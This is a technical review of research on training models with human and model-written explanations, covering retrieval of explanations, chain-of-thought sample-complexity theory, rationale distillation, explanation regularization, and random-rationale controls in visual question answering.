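In *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, Hase and Bansal (2021) classify the uses of an explanation by where it enters the fitting of a model. Training looks for parameters $\theta$ that are probable given the inputs $X$ and the labels $Y$:

$$p(\theta \mid X, Y) \;\propto\; p(\theta)\int p(Y \mid Z, X, \theta)\, p(Z \mid X)\, dZ$$

Here $Z$ stands for any extra information the model reads before answering, and $p(\theta)$ is the prior, which expresses a preference among models before training uses the labels.

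One example comes from e-SNLI, a collection of about 549,000 training examples in which annotators explained the relation between two sentences. The first sentence is about a baby who has played with her other toys and now wants to try a guitar. The second is "A blonde baby." The label is "neutral" because the first sentence neither supports nor rules out the second. The annotator explained, "Not all babies are blonde."

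As a target, this explanation is part of $Y$ along with the label, and the model learns to write both. As an input, it is part of $X$ or $Z$, and the model reads it before choosing a label. As a prior, it biases training toward some parameters over others. Most of the highlight methods use explanations as priors. For example, marking "superb" in a film review favors some sets of word weights over others. Someone must decide how an explanation translates into a preference among models, which is easy for a marked word and much harder for a sentence like the one about babies.

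Using simple regression models, Hase and Bansal show that one piece of information can have the same effect in more than one of these roles, so the role alone doesn't determine whether an explanation helps. In the studies they reviewed, however, training on written explanations as targets had made no difference to accuracy. Pipelines that wrote an explanation and then used it to answer had not produced lasting improvements either.

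Hase and Bansal therefore favored using explanations as inputs. Their system stores the explanations that people wrote for the training examples. For each new example, it retrieves the explanations that seem most relevant and processes them together with the example. People don't need to explain the new example itself. Doing so would be expensive and could reveal the label.

### A task on which explanations should help

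To find out when this works, Hase and Bansal built an artificial task with a hidden rule. Each example is a list of 20 whole numbers. One list begins with 962 and 1, and the other 18 numbers include two 80s, one 40, seven 17s and two 27s.

The label depends on which of two numbers appears more often. The first entry, 962, is an index that determines two candidate pairs, 80 and 40 or 17 and 27. The second entry, 1, selects 80 and 40. The 80s outnumber the 40s, so the label is 1. The explanation, (962, 80, 40, 17, 27), gives the index and its candidate pairs.

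The training set had 5,000 lists with 500 different indexes, so each hidden rule had only ten examples. RoBERTa, a pretrained language model similar to BERT, scored below 65% without explanations and above 98% with retrieved explanations. Training on ten times as many lists without explanations helped less, raising accuracy only to 87%.

The advantage of giving RoBERTa the rules depended on the number of examples per rule. When the data contained only a few rules, with hundreds or thousands of examples of each, RoBERTa learned the rules from the labels and did as well as when it was given them. Highlights also helped most when many possibilities were consistent with the labels.

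Telling the model the correct reason was not always enough. In one variation, the explanation named only the two numbers that mattered, yet accuracy stayed around 75%. Hase and Bansal suggest that the model was checking both candidate pairs and answering 1 if either comparison gave that answer. A person would read the two extra numbers as an instruction to count them, but nothing in the model's training had taught it to treat two more numbers at the end of a list as an instruction.

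### Six preconditions and three null results

Hase and Bansal then tried retrieval on three collections of human explanations. Besides e-SNLI, they used TACRED and SemEval, in which a model has to name the relation between two marked items in a sentence, such as a person and that person's spouse. They ran nine comparisons with training sets of different sizes, and none showed a statistically significant improvement. These are the accuracies in percent with the full training sets:

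| | Without explanations | With retrieved explanations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 91.06 | 91.41 | +0.35 |
| SemEval | 76.94 | 76.91 | −0.03 |
| TACRED | 88.29 | 88.59 | +0.30 |

Across all nine comparisons, the differences ranged from −0.35 to +0.63 points. The uncertainty was large enough that the comparisons could have missed a gain of about one point, but not the much larger effect seen on the artificial task. Increasing the number of labelled TACRED examples from 5,000 to 10,000 gave a significant gain of 1.28 points. The TACRED and SemEval results are also a weak test of explanations in general, because people had explained only 169 and 203 of the training examples, respectively.

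From the artificial task, Hase and Bansal derived six preconditions for success and argued that at least one must have failed on the real data:

1. The model can infer useful hidden information better from the input and explanation together than from the input alone.
2. An easily computed feature links each new example to the relevant explanations. Removing the index from the lists lowered accuracy from 98.6% to 54.7%.
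3. Some explanations are relevant to examples other than the ones for which people wrote them.
4. The model knows, or can learn, how to interpret the explanations.
5. The classifier is reasonably good before the retrieval component starts to learn.
6. The retrieval component is reasonably good before the classifier starts to learn.

The last two preconditions concern retrieval systems, but the others apply more widely. "Not all babies are blonde" probably fails the first, since a pretrained model has most likely learned this already. It does little better on the third, because few other examples depend on babies' hair color. Hase and Bansal do not establish which precondition failed on which dataset. They expected models that store more knowledge to need fewer explanations but make better use of those they receive.

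### Label leakage in e-SNLI

The explanations in e-SNLI are prone to label leakage. Explanations of the form "Not all X are Y" tend to go with the label "neutral", so a classifier that reads the annotator's explanation of a test example can answer without reading the premise or the hypothesis. Hase and Bansal warn that researchers could mistake the annotator's work for an improvement in the model.

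They therefore never let a model read the explanation of the example it was classifying, even in training. When they retrieved explanations of other examples for the relation tasks, they usually included those examples' labels. They left the labels out for e-SNLI because the structure of an explanation already made its label easy to infer.

Leakage may also help explain why e-SNLI explanations did little as training targets, although this is an inference. A model that begins to write "Not all babies" has in effect already predicted "neutral". It must already have compared the two sentences and detected that the first doesn't mention hair color, which is the whole task. The explanation restates the decision and contains no intermediate result that would make the decision easier.

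In the solution to the problem about Roger's tennis balls, the last line, 5 + 6 = 11, also states the answer, but the line before it, that two cans of three balls make six, doesn't. That earlier line is easier to produce than the answer, and it makes the answer easier to produce. In Hase and Bansal's terms, a worked step is a target during training and becomes an input when the model uses it to write the next step.

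### The parity of a few bits

A small puzzle shows what such steps can add. A rule picks out some of the bits (0s and 1s) in a string, and the label is their parity, which is 1 if an odd number of the chosen bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The learner has to discover which bits the rule picks. In this example, the strings have four bits and the rule picks bits 1, 3 and 4. The running totals give the parity of the chosen bits up to each position.

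| String | Label | Running totals |
|---|---|---|
| 1010 | 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| 0110 | 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| 1111 | 1 | 1, 1, 0, 1 |

There are 16 possible rules, one for each subset of the four bits. Each of the three labels eliminates half of the remaining rules, which leaves the true rule and one that picks only bit 2. These two rules have no bit in common, but both give the labels 0, 1 and 1, so a learner with labels alone still cannot choose between them.

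With running totals, the string 1111 is enough to identify the rule. The total changes at positions 1, 3 and 4 but not at position 2, so the rule counts bits 1, 3 and 4. Every position that contains a 1 shows whether the rule counts that bit.

Running totals save more examples as the string gets longer. For random strings of 20 bits, a learner needs 27 labelled examples to have a 99% chance of identifying the rule, because the labels have to eliminate about a million subsets. With running totals it needs 11 for the same chance, because it only has to see a 1 in each position at least once.

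Labels also make the search harder. A rule that picks bits 1 and 3 is nearly correct, but it agrees with the true labels only when bit 4 is 0, which is half the time, no more often than a completely wrong rule. A learner that improves its guess gradually, as neural networks do, therefore gets almost no sign that it is close. Algebra can solve the puzzle from noise-free labels without searching, but ordinary network training doesn't work that way. With running totals, each step gives separate feedback about one bit.

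A learner that knows the rule still has to compute the answer. A Transformer needs working memory for a long series of dependent steps, and the running totals provide it. Each new total requires only the previous one and one new bit. A network could memorize all 16 answers for four-bit strings, but a long enough string will exceed what it can compute in one pass.

This may explain the contrast between arithmetic and e-SNLI. Worked steps would help because they split a computation too large for one pass into parts that each fit in one. Most e-SNLI explanations would not help, because the model has to make the judgment before it can explain it.

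### What learning theory says about visible steps

Learning theory supports part of this explanation. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi et al., 2025) studies a generator $f$ that reads a string and adds one token. Repeating this $T$ times produces a chain of thought whose last token is the answer. The learner knows which class of generators $f$ belongs to and has to learn to predict the answers. It trains on either the answers alone or the complete chains.

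The difficulty depends on the size of the class. For an infinite class, theorists often measure size by the VC dimension $D$, the largest number of inputs to which the class can assign 0s and 1s in every possible combination. To reach an error of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, Joshi and colleagues proved that these numbers of examples are enough:

$$m_{\text{answers}} = O\!\left(\frac{D\,T\log(1/\varepsilon)+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right) \qquad m_{\text{chains}} = O\!\left(\frac{D\log T\,\log(1/\varepsilon)+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

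For $D = 10$ and $T = 100$, the product $DT$ is 1,000 and $D\log_2 T$ is about 66. The formulas leave out constant factors, so these numbers show how the requirements scale and are not counts of examples.

The proof depends on using the same generator at every step. If the chains are visible, $m$ chains of $T$ steps give $mT$ ordinary examples, each consisting of the text so far and the next token. Any generator that fits them all is a good candidate. If only the answers are visible, the learner has to allow for every string the generator might have written along the way, and the number of possible strings doubles with each step.

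The gap depends on the class of generators. Joshi and colleagues constructed classes for which learning from answers alone requires a number of examples proportional to $DT$. But if a class contains a finite number $N$ of generators, their upper bound on the number of examples needed grows with $\log N$ whether or not the learner sees the chains.

*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* settled much of what remained open. With visible chains, the number of examples needed does not depend on $T$, as long as $D$ is finite. With answers alone, it can follow almost any standard rate from no growth to linear growth in $T$, depending on the class. Li (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, then proved that learning to reproduce an entire chain without error takes no more examples, up to a constant factor, than the hardest case of learning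 to predict one token. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) aims to reach such rates with simple, efficient algorithms.

Chains can also reduce computing time, even when they reduce the number of examples needed only slightly or not at all. Joshi and colleagues consider generators that produce each bit by checking whether a fixed weighted sum of the last $d$ bits passes a threshold. With the chains visible, linear programming can find suitable weights in polynomial time. With only the answers, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn to predict them even moderately better than chance, assuming that a certain family of circuits is hard to learn. That assumption follows from standard beliefs in cryptography, such as that RSA encryption is hard to invert. Nobody had shown that chains reduce the number of examples needed for this class.

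They also constructed a class of generators that can imitate any computer program. When the chains are visible, the number of examples needed depends mainly on the program's length and hardly at all on its running time, and learning takes time polynomial in that running time. A short program can run for a very long time, so a few worked examples could be enough to learn a procedure that would be impractical to learn from its outputs alone.

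### How much one worked example is worth

These results describe the effect of a chain's length but not how informative its steps are. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, measure this by how often a wrong model would reveal itself. Let $h_\star$ be the true model and $h$ a rival that gives wrong answers on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The chain-of-thought information is

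$$I(\varepsilon) = \inf_{h}\; -\log \Pr\big[\,h \text{ and } h_\star \text{ give the same chain and the same answer}\,\big]$$

where the infimum picks out the rival that is hardest to detect. With $N$ possible models, the number of worked examples that suffices is

$$m = \frac{\log N + \log(1/\delta)}{I(\varepsilon)}$$

With answers alone, the usual guarantee has $\varepsilon$ in place of $I(\varepsilon)$. Suppose the incorrect predictor that is hardest to rule out gives the wrong answer on 1% of inputs but writes steps that differ from the correct ones on half of all inputs. Then $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and $I(\varepsilon)$ is about 0.69, so one worked example provides about as much information as 69 answers.

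Altabaa and colleagues tested the measure on small automata, machines that read a string symbol by symbol and move between a few internal states. The answer was whether the machine accepted the string, and the chain was the sequence of states it passed through. These states resemble the running totals in the parity puzzle, where the state is the parity so far. For strings of ten symbols, the theory predicted that chains would reduce the number of examples needed about 600-fold, and the reduction in simulations was between 100-fold and 1,000-fold. Most of the information came from the early part of the chain. For a class of threshold generators like those above, the predicted reduction was only sixfold, and the reduction in simulations was about fivefold.

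Because the measure depends only on the hardest rival, it can also underestimate the saving in examples. In the parity puzzle, the hardest rival differs from the true rule in one bit, and the label rules it out exactly as often as the running totals do. The measure therefore shows no benefit, even though the totals quickly eliminate the many rivals that differ in several bits, which reduces the number of examples needed for 20-bit strings from 27 to 11.

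All these guarantees assume that some model in the class generated every training chain exactly. Under this assumption, seeing the chain never reduces the information available, but it may add nothing beyond the answer, for example when the chain is unrelated to how the model computes its answers.

Training on chains can do harm when no model in the class can reproduce them. Altabaa and colleagues describe such a class, in which some model still gives every answer correctly. Training on answers alone would work there, but a learner that chooses the model with the fewest chain errors has no guarantee of finding a good one. Human explanations are closer to this case than to one in which some model can reproduce every chain. Two people explain the same label differently and omit different steps, and their explanations may not describe a procedure that a small model can carry out.

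### A comparison on 18 tasks

By the time these theories appeared, model-written reasoning had largely replaced human explanations in this kind of training. In *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023), Hsieh and colleagues trained small models on labels and on rationales written by a much larger model, and reported that this took less data than standard training. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025), Zhu, Xu and colleagues observed that adding such rationales was becoming the default for training smaller models, and tested whether that default was justified.

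The 18 datasets covered arithmetic, common sense, sentiment and topic, paraphrase, inference between sentences, word meanings and pronoun reference. For each, GPT-3.5 wrote reasoning for 20,000 training examples, and the researchers kept only reasoning that led to the correct answer. They trained LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from 2023, either to give the answer directly or to write the reasoning first. At test time, each model answered every question ten times, and its most frequent answer counted as its final answer.

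Training on reasoning raised accuracy by more than 40 percentage points on all four arithmetic datasets and helped on two sets of school science questions. But it lowered accuracy on 11 of the 18 datasets. Accuracy still fell on some tasks with a different model, different instructions for writing rationales or different training settings, and when stronger models wrote the reasoning.

To see why, Zhu and colleagues replaced each rationale with a meaningless sequence of the same length. Accuracy returned to the level of training on answers alone, so the harm came from the rationales' content, not their length. They also read 100 cases in which the model with reasoning was wrong and the model without it was right. The reasoning was illogical in 57, missed the point in 18, and only repeated the question in 23. The model reasoned correctly and then gave a different answer in only two. In one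 trivial rationale, the model noted that a question about Willie Davis's position in baseball was about a position, and concluded that it belonged to the category "entity" when the correct category was "human beings".

These errors suggest how explanations can make an easy task harder. A model that could have classified the question immediately writes a sentence about it first, then bases its answer on that sentence even if it is misleading. In arithmetic, this dependence is useful because the written steps contain results that the model needs.

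Zhu and colleagues attribute the pattern to task difficulty. Rationales helped most on tasks where the model trained on answers alone had low accuracy, and on tasks for which the untrained LLaMA-2 wrote longer reasoning. The relationship with accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that already scores 95% can gain at most 5 points. The relationship with reasoning length doesn't have this problem, but it was not significant when GPT-3.5 wrote the reasoning. The results fit the idea that steps help by carrying out computation, but they don't separate the need for computation from other kinds of difficulty.

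On 12 of the 18 datasets, the models' confidence also matched their accuracy more closely after training on reasoning than after training on answers. The researchers defined confidence as the share of a model's ten answers that agreed, and measured its average distance from actual accuracy. Across five of the datasets with the largest improvements, this distance was 0.51 after training on answers and 0.06 after training on reasoning.

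### Explanations in prompts and scientific rationales

Two studies from 2026 complicate the division between computation and judgment. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) added explanations to the worked examples in a prompt, without changing the model's parameters. They tested four models on six benchmarks and compared explanations from people, from the model under test and from another language model. They chose prompt examples that the model had previously answered wrongly.

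On classification tasks, adding explanations to examples often raised accuracy, and explanations from another language model were competitive with human ones. In mathematics, the effect depended more on the model and the source of the explanation. Swapping explanations between examples showed that the models tolerated some mismatch, but that matching each explanation to its example contributed to the gains.

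This is roughly the opposite of what Zhu and colleagues found, but the two studies use explanations differently. In a prompt, an explanation is an input that can clarify the task, for example by showing where the line between "neutral" and "contradiction" falls. It can help even if it contains no computation, as long as the model can interpret it. The four models had learned to follow instructions, so they probably met Hase and Bansal's fourth precondition much better than RoBERTa did. They may also have already known how to solve mathematical problems step by step, in which case a few more worked examples would add little.

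Cohen and Hope (2026), in *MUSE*, returned to rationales as targets, this time for open-ended scientific problems. They extracted 32,557 combinations of a technical problem, a solution and the authors' reason for choosing it from research papers. They trained two models with 32 billion parameters to go from the problem either straight to the solution or to the rationale and then the solution. Training combined imitation with reinforcement learning. GPT-5, which did not know which version it was reading, graded solutions to 156 new problems from 1 to 10. These are the average grades for Qwen3-32B:

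| | Before this training | Trained on solutions | Trained on rationales and solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.21 | 3.09 | 3.80 |
| Feasibility | 7.21 | 6.89 | 7.18 |
| Technical detail | 4.53 | 3.22 | 4.05 |

All three differences between the two kinds of training were significant, and GPT-5 preferred the rationale version's solution on 63% of the problems and the other version's on 21%. But neither version surpassed the original model, so the rationales only reduced the damage done by training. The other model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, showed no significant difference.

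The data were also imperfect. The researchers had a language model check a sample of the records against the papers. It judged only 61.5% fully correct, and the rationale matched the justification given in the paper in 74.3%. Cohen and Hope call the experiment preliminary, but it shows that a reason can be a useful target even when it isn't a calculation, perhaps because stating why a method suits a problem narrows the choice of methods before the model picks one.

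### Prediction: tasks gain when the steps do part of the work

Zhu and colleagues use difficulty to forecast where training on rationales will help. The prediction here is an inference that replaces difficulty with a narrower cause and covers chain-of-thought supervision in general. Supervising the reasoning should help most on tasks whose answers depend on a series of intermediate results, where each result is easy to obtain from the ones before it and the same procedure applies across many problems, as in long calculations, proofs and programs. It should add little, and may do harm, on tasks that a model can already judge in one pass, such as the sentiment of a review or the topic of a news story. As models improve, more tasks should fall into this second group, because a stronger model can do more before it writes anything.

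Harder tasks usually have more dependent steps, so a fair test would separate difficulty from the number of steps. Researchers could choose two groups of tasks on which a model trained only on answers is equally accurate, one hard because the tasks require many dependent steps and the other because they require subtle judgment. They could then add supervised reasoning to the training for both groups. The prediction that supervised reasoning helps more on tasks with many dependent steps would fail if both groups improved equally.

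## Performance on new data, and controls with random rationales

Most of the tests described so far were in-distribution, so they may understate the value of rationales. A shortcut such as treating "film" as a sign of a negative review works just as well on more reviews from the same collection, so removing it doesn't improve results there. The benefit should appear on reviews from another source, where the shortcut fails. Some researchers have found large benefits of this kind, but others have sometimes found the same benefits after training with random or irrelevant rationales, so it is unclear whether the models learned anything from the reasons people gave.

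### Gains on unfamiliar text

In *ER-TEST*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) compared 18 versions of explanation regularization on familiar and unfamiliar data. They trained BigBird, a relative of BERT that can read long texts, on the label loss plus $\Phi$. The term $\Phi$ measures the mismatch between the highlight (1 for each marked word, 0 for the rest) and an estimate, from 0 to 1, of each word's influence on the model. The 18 versions combine three ways of estimating influence with six choices of $\Phi$. The estimates come from multiplying each word's input by its gradient, from the attention weights in the model's last layer, or from an extra component that learns to predict which words matter.

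The choice of $\Phi$ determines how strictly the model must follow the highlight. Suppose "superb" is highlighted in "Thin plot, superb acting", and the model gives the four words importance scores of 0.2, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.5. The mean absolute error is (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.5)/4 = 0.3, and training can lower it by pushing "superb" towards 1 and "acting" towards 0. Order loss, a looser measure, only requires every highlighted word to score higher than every other word. "Superb" already does, so the order loss is zero and doesn't push the scores to change.

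Joshi and colleagues trained sentiment models on short film reviews (SST) and tested them on Amazon product reviews, Yelp restaurant reviews and the long film reviews that Zaidan and colleagues had collected. They trained other models on e-SNLI and tested them on MNLI, which has the same task but more varied sentences. The table gives accuracy for sentiment and macro F1 for e-SNLI and MNLI. Macro F1 averages a score for each label, which falls when a model misses examples of that label or assigns that label to other examples.

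| | SST (familiar) | Amazon | Yelp | Long film reviews | e-SNLI (familiar) | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 46.2 |
| Attention, KL divergence | 94.3 | 91.4 | 94.6 | 96.7 | 77.4 | 49.7 |
| Gradient, order loss | 94.4 | 89.5 | 88.0 | 84.5 | 79.1 | 55.3 |
| Learned component, cross-entropy | 94.1 | 86.4 | 83.6 | 74.7 | 69.1 | 40.9 |

Joshi and colleagues report no significant gains on familiar data but several on unfamiliar data. The largest were on the long film reviews, from 89.8% to 96.7%, and on MNLI, from 46.2 to 55.3. All six versions that used attention beat the unpenalized model on all four unfamiliar datasets.

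These results come from only three training runs per version, and the two largest gains are each the best of 18. The unpenalized model was unstable on the long film reviews, where its standard deviation was 6.8 points, about as large as the gain. A one-sided Welch's t-test, which the researchers also used, gives a p-value of about 0.11 for the film reviews and 0.03 for MNLI when applied to the published averages and standard deviations, so the MNLI gain is better supported. On familiar data, there was clearly no gain for SST, but the result for e-SNLI is less clear because five of the six gradient versions gained between 2.6 and 2.9 points.

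Some versions did considerably worse than no penalty. The combination that gave the best MNLI score lost 5 points on the long film reviews. With the learned component, accuracy on Amazon reviews fell under every choice of $\Phi$, and in the worst case accuracy on long film reviews fell to 74.7%. Joshi and colleagues suggest this happened because they had trained that component to match human highlights and help with the task, but not to reflect what the model relied on. If the estimate is unfaithful, a model can satisfy the penalty without changing which words it uses.

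They also tested the models on film reviews that people had edited to reverse the verdict. A model succeeded on a review only if it classified the original and every edited version correctly. At best, the success rate rose from 73.9% to 81.8%. On a similar test for sentence pairs, it rose only from 16.8% to 19.3%.

### When a word list does as well

A general list of sentiment words could largely replace human highlights on individual reviews. Joshi and colleagues merged two published lists, about 170,000 words and phrases in all, and treated every listed word in a review as highlighted. With the gradient estimate and mean absolute error, the list gave 95.8% on the long film reviews and the human highlights gave 95.5%. The two tied on Amazon reviews, the highlights led by half a point on Yelp, and the list did slightly better on the edited reviews.

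This comparison suggests that the models gained little from a particular reader's reasons for judging a particular review. It doesn't show that any highlights would work, because the list contains real information about sentiment. The list did worse on synthetic sentences written to test specific skills, such as handling negation. On these sentences, only one of the six versions that used the list had a lower average failure rate than the unpenalized model.

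Rationales based on a word list can also make a classifier worse. For hate speech, Joshi and colleagues used a list of words for social groups, which a classifier should not treat as signs of hate, and marked all other words as important. They then measured how much the false positive rate varied with the group a post mentioned. Four of the five penalties they tried increased this disparity on all three datasets. Only order loss reduced it, from 1.11 to 0.56 on the familiar dataset.

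The amount of highlighting had an equally irregular effect. Models scored 92.4% on the long film reviews when a random 5% of the training reviews had highlights, 86.2% with 15%, 89.8% with 50% and 95.5% with all of them. If the models were learning from the content of the highlights, more highlights should have helped more. Each setting had only three runs, so chance could explain the pattern, but so could a benefit that has little to do with what was highlighted.

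A random-rationale control could help settle this, but none of the four questions Joshi and colleagues investigated involved training on random or irrelevant highlights. In their results, "random" refers to how they chose the reviews, which had genuine highlights. Their comparison of highlights and labels for equal annotation time also leaves the question open.

### Ignoring distracting sentences

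Another way to test robustness is to add irrelevant text to the test examples. In principle, an extract-then-predict model has an advantage because it can leave that text out of its rationale. Chen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, added sentences that imitate evidence without changing the correct answer. In one example, a passage supports the claim "Jennifer Lopez was married", and the added sentence reads "Jason Bourne was unmarried."

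On four of five tasks, extract-then-predict models lost less accuracy than an ordinary BERT model that read everything when text was added to the input. On beer reviews, with additions such as "The tea looks horrible", the best extract-then-predict model fell from 95.4% to 89.7%, while the ordinary model fell from 93.8% to 59.5%. On the fifth task, hotel reviews, the extract-then-predict model lost more accuracy than the ordinary model. Its extractor almost always selected "clean" or "dirty", even in a sentence about a car.

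Three of the tasks had evidence sentences that could serve as human highlights. The table gives scores before and after the added sentence.

| | FEVER | MultiRC | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 90.7 → 77.9 | 70.7 → 63.0 | 87.2 → 59.1 |
| Extract-then-predict | 87.8 → 82.6 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 77.1 → 56.5 |
| The same, trained on highlights | 90.2 → 81.4 | 68.7 → 63.7 | 86.5 → 56.5 |

Training on highlights made scores drop 3 to 9 points more under the attack, and Chen and colleagues warn that models may overfit to human rationales. A milder reading is that the highlights improved accuracy only on clean text, since they raised scores there by 2 to 9 points and left scores on the altered text almost unchanged. On SQuAD, where models find the answer to a question in a passage, the ordinary model still scored highest after the attack.

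When the distracting sentence came first in a FEVER passage, the extractor trained on human highlights selected it in 88% of cases, compared with 56% for the extractor trained without them. This is likely because evidence for a claim usually resembles the claim, so an extractor can match most human highlights by picking sentences that resemble it. The distracting sentences were designed to resemble the claim too. Chen and colleagues do not test this explanation.

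Showing the model what to ignore worked better. Chen and colleagues inserted two random Wikipedia sentences into each training passage and penalized the extractor for selecting them. For the model trained on highlights, this reduced the loss on FEVER from 8.8 to 3.9 points. This form of supervision needs no annotator, because the researchers know which sentences they inserted. Ross and colleagues needed no annotator for their planted squares for the same reason.

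### Random cues that work as well as human ones

The strongest challenge to the value of human rationales comes from visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about photographs. Models often ignore the photograph and give the usual answer to that kind of question. Researchers therefore built the VQA-CPv2 dataset, in which the usual answers differ between training and test, so a model that has memorized them does badly. For example, "white" might be the most common answer to questions about color in training, and "red" the most common in the test.

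Two methods for making models use the photograph, HINT and SCR, had raised accuracy on this test by 8 to 10 points. Both measure how sensitive the answer is to each region of the photograph. HINT penalizes a model if the ranking of regions by sensitivity differs from a ranking based on human attention maps. SCR uses people's written explanations to identify the important regions and penalizes a model if a less important region influences the correct answer more than an important one does.

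Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated both methods with the wrong regions. In one variant they inverted the human importance scores, so training favored the parts of the image people had found irrelevant. In others they drew the scores at random, either just once or again on every pass through the data. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

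| Importance scores | HINT, test | HINT, training | SCR, test | SCR, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 84.0 | 40.1 | 84.0 |
| Human | 48.2 | 73.9 | 49.1 | 75.9 |
| Irrelevant regions | 48.0 | 71.2 | 49.2 | 75.7 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 72.0 | 49.1 | 70.0 |
| Random, redrawn each pass | 48.1 | 71.9 | 49.2 | 69.6 |

The differences in test accuracy between models trained with human, irrelevant and random scores were not statistically significant. On about nine questions in ten, a model trained with human scores and one trained with irrelevant or random scores were either both right or both wrong.

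Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to regularization, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. They argue that the models were forgetting the usual answers, which helps when those answers change. Every version lowered training accuracy by at least 8 points. On VQAv2, where the usual answers stay the same, the same training lowered accuracy on held-out questions from 64.4% to about 61% with human scores, and to between 59% and 62% with the other versions.

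They then looked for a cheaper way to get the same effect. Their penalty, added to the normal loss, trains the model to give every possible answer a score of zero, including the correct one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{BCE}(\mathbf{p}, \mathbf{y}) + \lambda\,\text{BCE}(\mathbf{p}, \mathbf{0})$$

BCE is binary cross-entropy, a standard measure of error; $\mathbf{p}$ holds the model's scores for all answers; $\mathbf{y}$ holds the targets; and $\lambda$ is 1. This method uses no information about the image regions. It reached 48.9% on the VQA-CPv2 test when applied to a fixed 1% of the training data and 48.2% when applied to all of it. HINT with human attention maps also reached 48.2%.

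A perfectly trained model would give the same answers with or without the penalty. For an answer with target $y$, the score that minimizes the combined loss is $y/(1+\lambda)$, so with $\lambda = 1$ every ideal score is half its target and the ranking of the answers is unchanged. The benefit must therefore come from how the penalty affects training. Shrestha and colleagues show that the penalty, like the other methods, lowers training accuracy, but they do not trace the effect inside the model.

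Models trained on the human maps relied on relevant regions more often than models trained on irrelevant or random maps. But for 70% of the correct answers with HINT and 80% with SCR, the most influential region was not among the three most relevant.

A mild form of regularization might also explain the results of Joshi and colleagues. Their models improved on unfamiliar data without losing accuracy on familiar data, which doesn't fit the cruder explanation that a model does better on new data by getting worse at the old. Mild regularization would also explain why a word list did as well as highlights, but so would the fact that the list contains real information about sentiment.

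### VisFIS and information that survives the control

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VISFIS*, designed a method for the same kind of task and tested it against random supervision from the start. Their loss combines the usual one with four objectives. For the question "What color is the umbrella?", about a photograph of a woman with an umbrella beside a car, the objectives are as follows:

- **Sufficiency:** the model should answer correctly when it sees only the umbrella.
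- **Uncertainty:** with the umbrella hidden, the model should spread its probability evenly over all answers.
- **Invariance:** the estimated importance of the woman and the car should be close to zero.
- **Alignment:** the model's importance estimates for all regions should match the human ones.

HINT uses only alignment. Sufficiency and uncertainty constrain the model's answers directly, so a model cannot satisfy them just by producing a better-looking importance map.

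Ying and colleagues split each of three datasets so that the usual answers differed between the familiar and the unfamiliar test. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the familiar test first.

| | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 71.4 / 36.8 | 51.8 / 31.8 | 37.5 / 28.8 |
| Labels, with random regions hidden | 71.7 / 39.1 | 51.6 / 31.7 | 38.0 / 29.3 |
| VisFIS | 72.8 / 43.8 | 54.8 / 34.9 | 38.8 / 31.2 |
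| VisFIS with random importance scores | 69.7 / 33.3 | 49.8 / 29.9 | 37.2 / 27.5 |

VisFIS improved accuracy on both kinds of test when trained with genuine scores. With random scores it did worse than training on labels alone, so its gains depend on the content of the annotations. These gains also did not require a loss of accuracy on familiar data, unlike those that Shrestha and colleagues examined. HINT, tested on the same splits, did not reliably beat the models that used no annotations.

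The random scores are a weak baseline, however, because they harm the model by training it to answer from irrelevant regions and to be unsure when it sees the umbrella. The model trained with random regions hidden is a better baseline, because hiding them regularizes the model without misleading it. On unfamiliar CLEVR-XAI questions, hiding random regions produced 2.3 of the 7 points that VisFIS gained over labels alone, so about a third of the improvement needed no annotation.

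VisFIS beat the better of the two versions without annotations by 4.7 points on unfamiliar CLEVR-XAI questions, 3.1 on GQA and 1.9 on VQA-HAT. Only the VQA-HAT annotations came from people, who used a mouse to reveal parts of a blurred image until they could answer the question. CLEVR-XAI consists of computer-generated scenes whose relevant objects are known exactly, and a program produced the GQA annotations by matching questions to labelled objects. The smallest gain therefore came from the only human annotations, though the datasets also differ in other ways. VisFIS helped a stronger model, LXMERT, less on unfamiliar CLEVR-XAI questions, raising its accuracy from 73.8% to 74.8%.

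### Plausible explanations and right answers

The method does not seem to work by making the model's explanations more like people's. Ying and colleagues found only a weak correlation across models between accuracy and plausibility, which is how closely explanations match people's (0.14, with a margin of error of 0.19). On CLEVR-XAI, the VisFIS models were 7 points more accurate on unfamiliar questions than models trained on labels, but their importance estimates matched the annotations less well, with a rank correlation of 0.23 instead of 0.29.

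Plausibility was related to accuracy when they also considered faithfulness. They measured faithfulness on about 4 million predictions by keeping or removing the regions that each explanation ranked highest and recording how the model's confidence changed. Among the most faithful explanations, the model was correct about 90% of the time when the explanation was most plausible and about 12.5% of the time when it was least plausible. Among the least faithful, plausibility had essentially no relationship with accuracy.

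These are correlations, and a model may produce a better explanation because it understood the question. But they fit the results for the learned component in ER-TEST, where training on a plausible but possibly unfaithful estimate did harm. They also suggest that a sensible explanation is evidence for the answer only to the extent that the model used it.

Ying and colleagues then asked whether tests of "right reasons" could identify models that would do well on new data. One test measured a model's accuracy when it saw only the important regions. Another measured its confidence when it saw only unimportant regions, and a third measured how often its answer stayed the same when unimportant regions were added or removed. For 100 models, they compared scores on these tests, which used familiar questions, with accuracy on unfamiliar questions.

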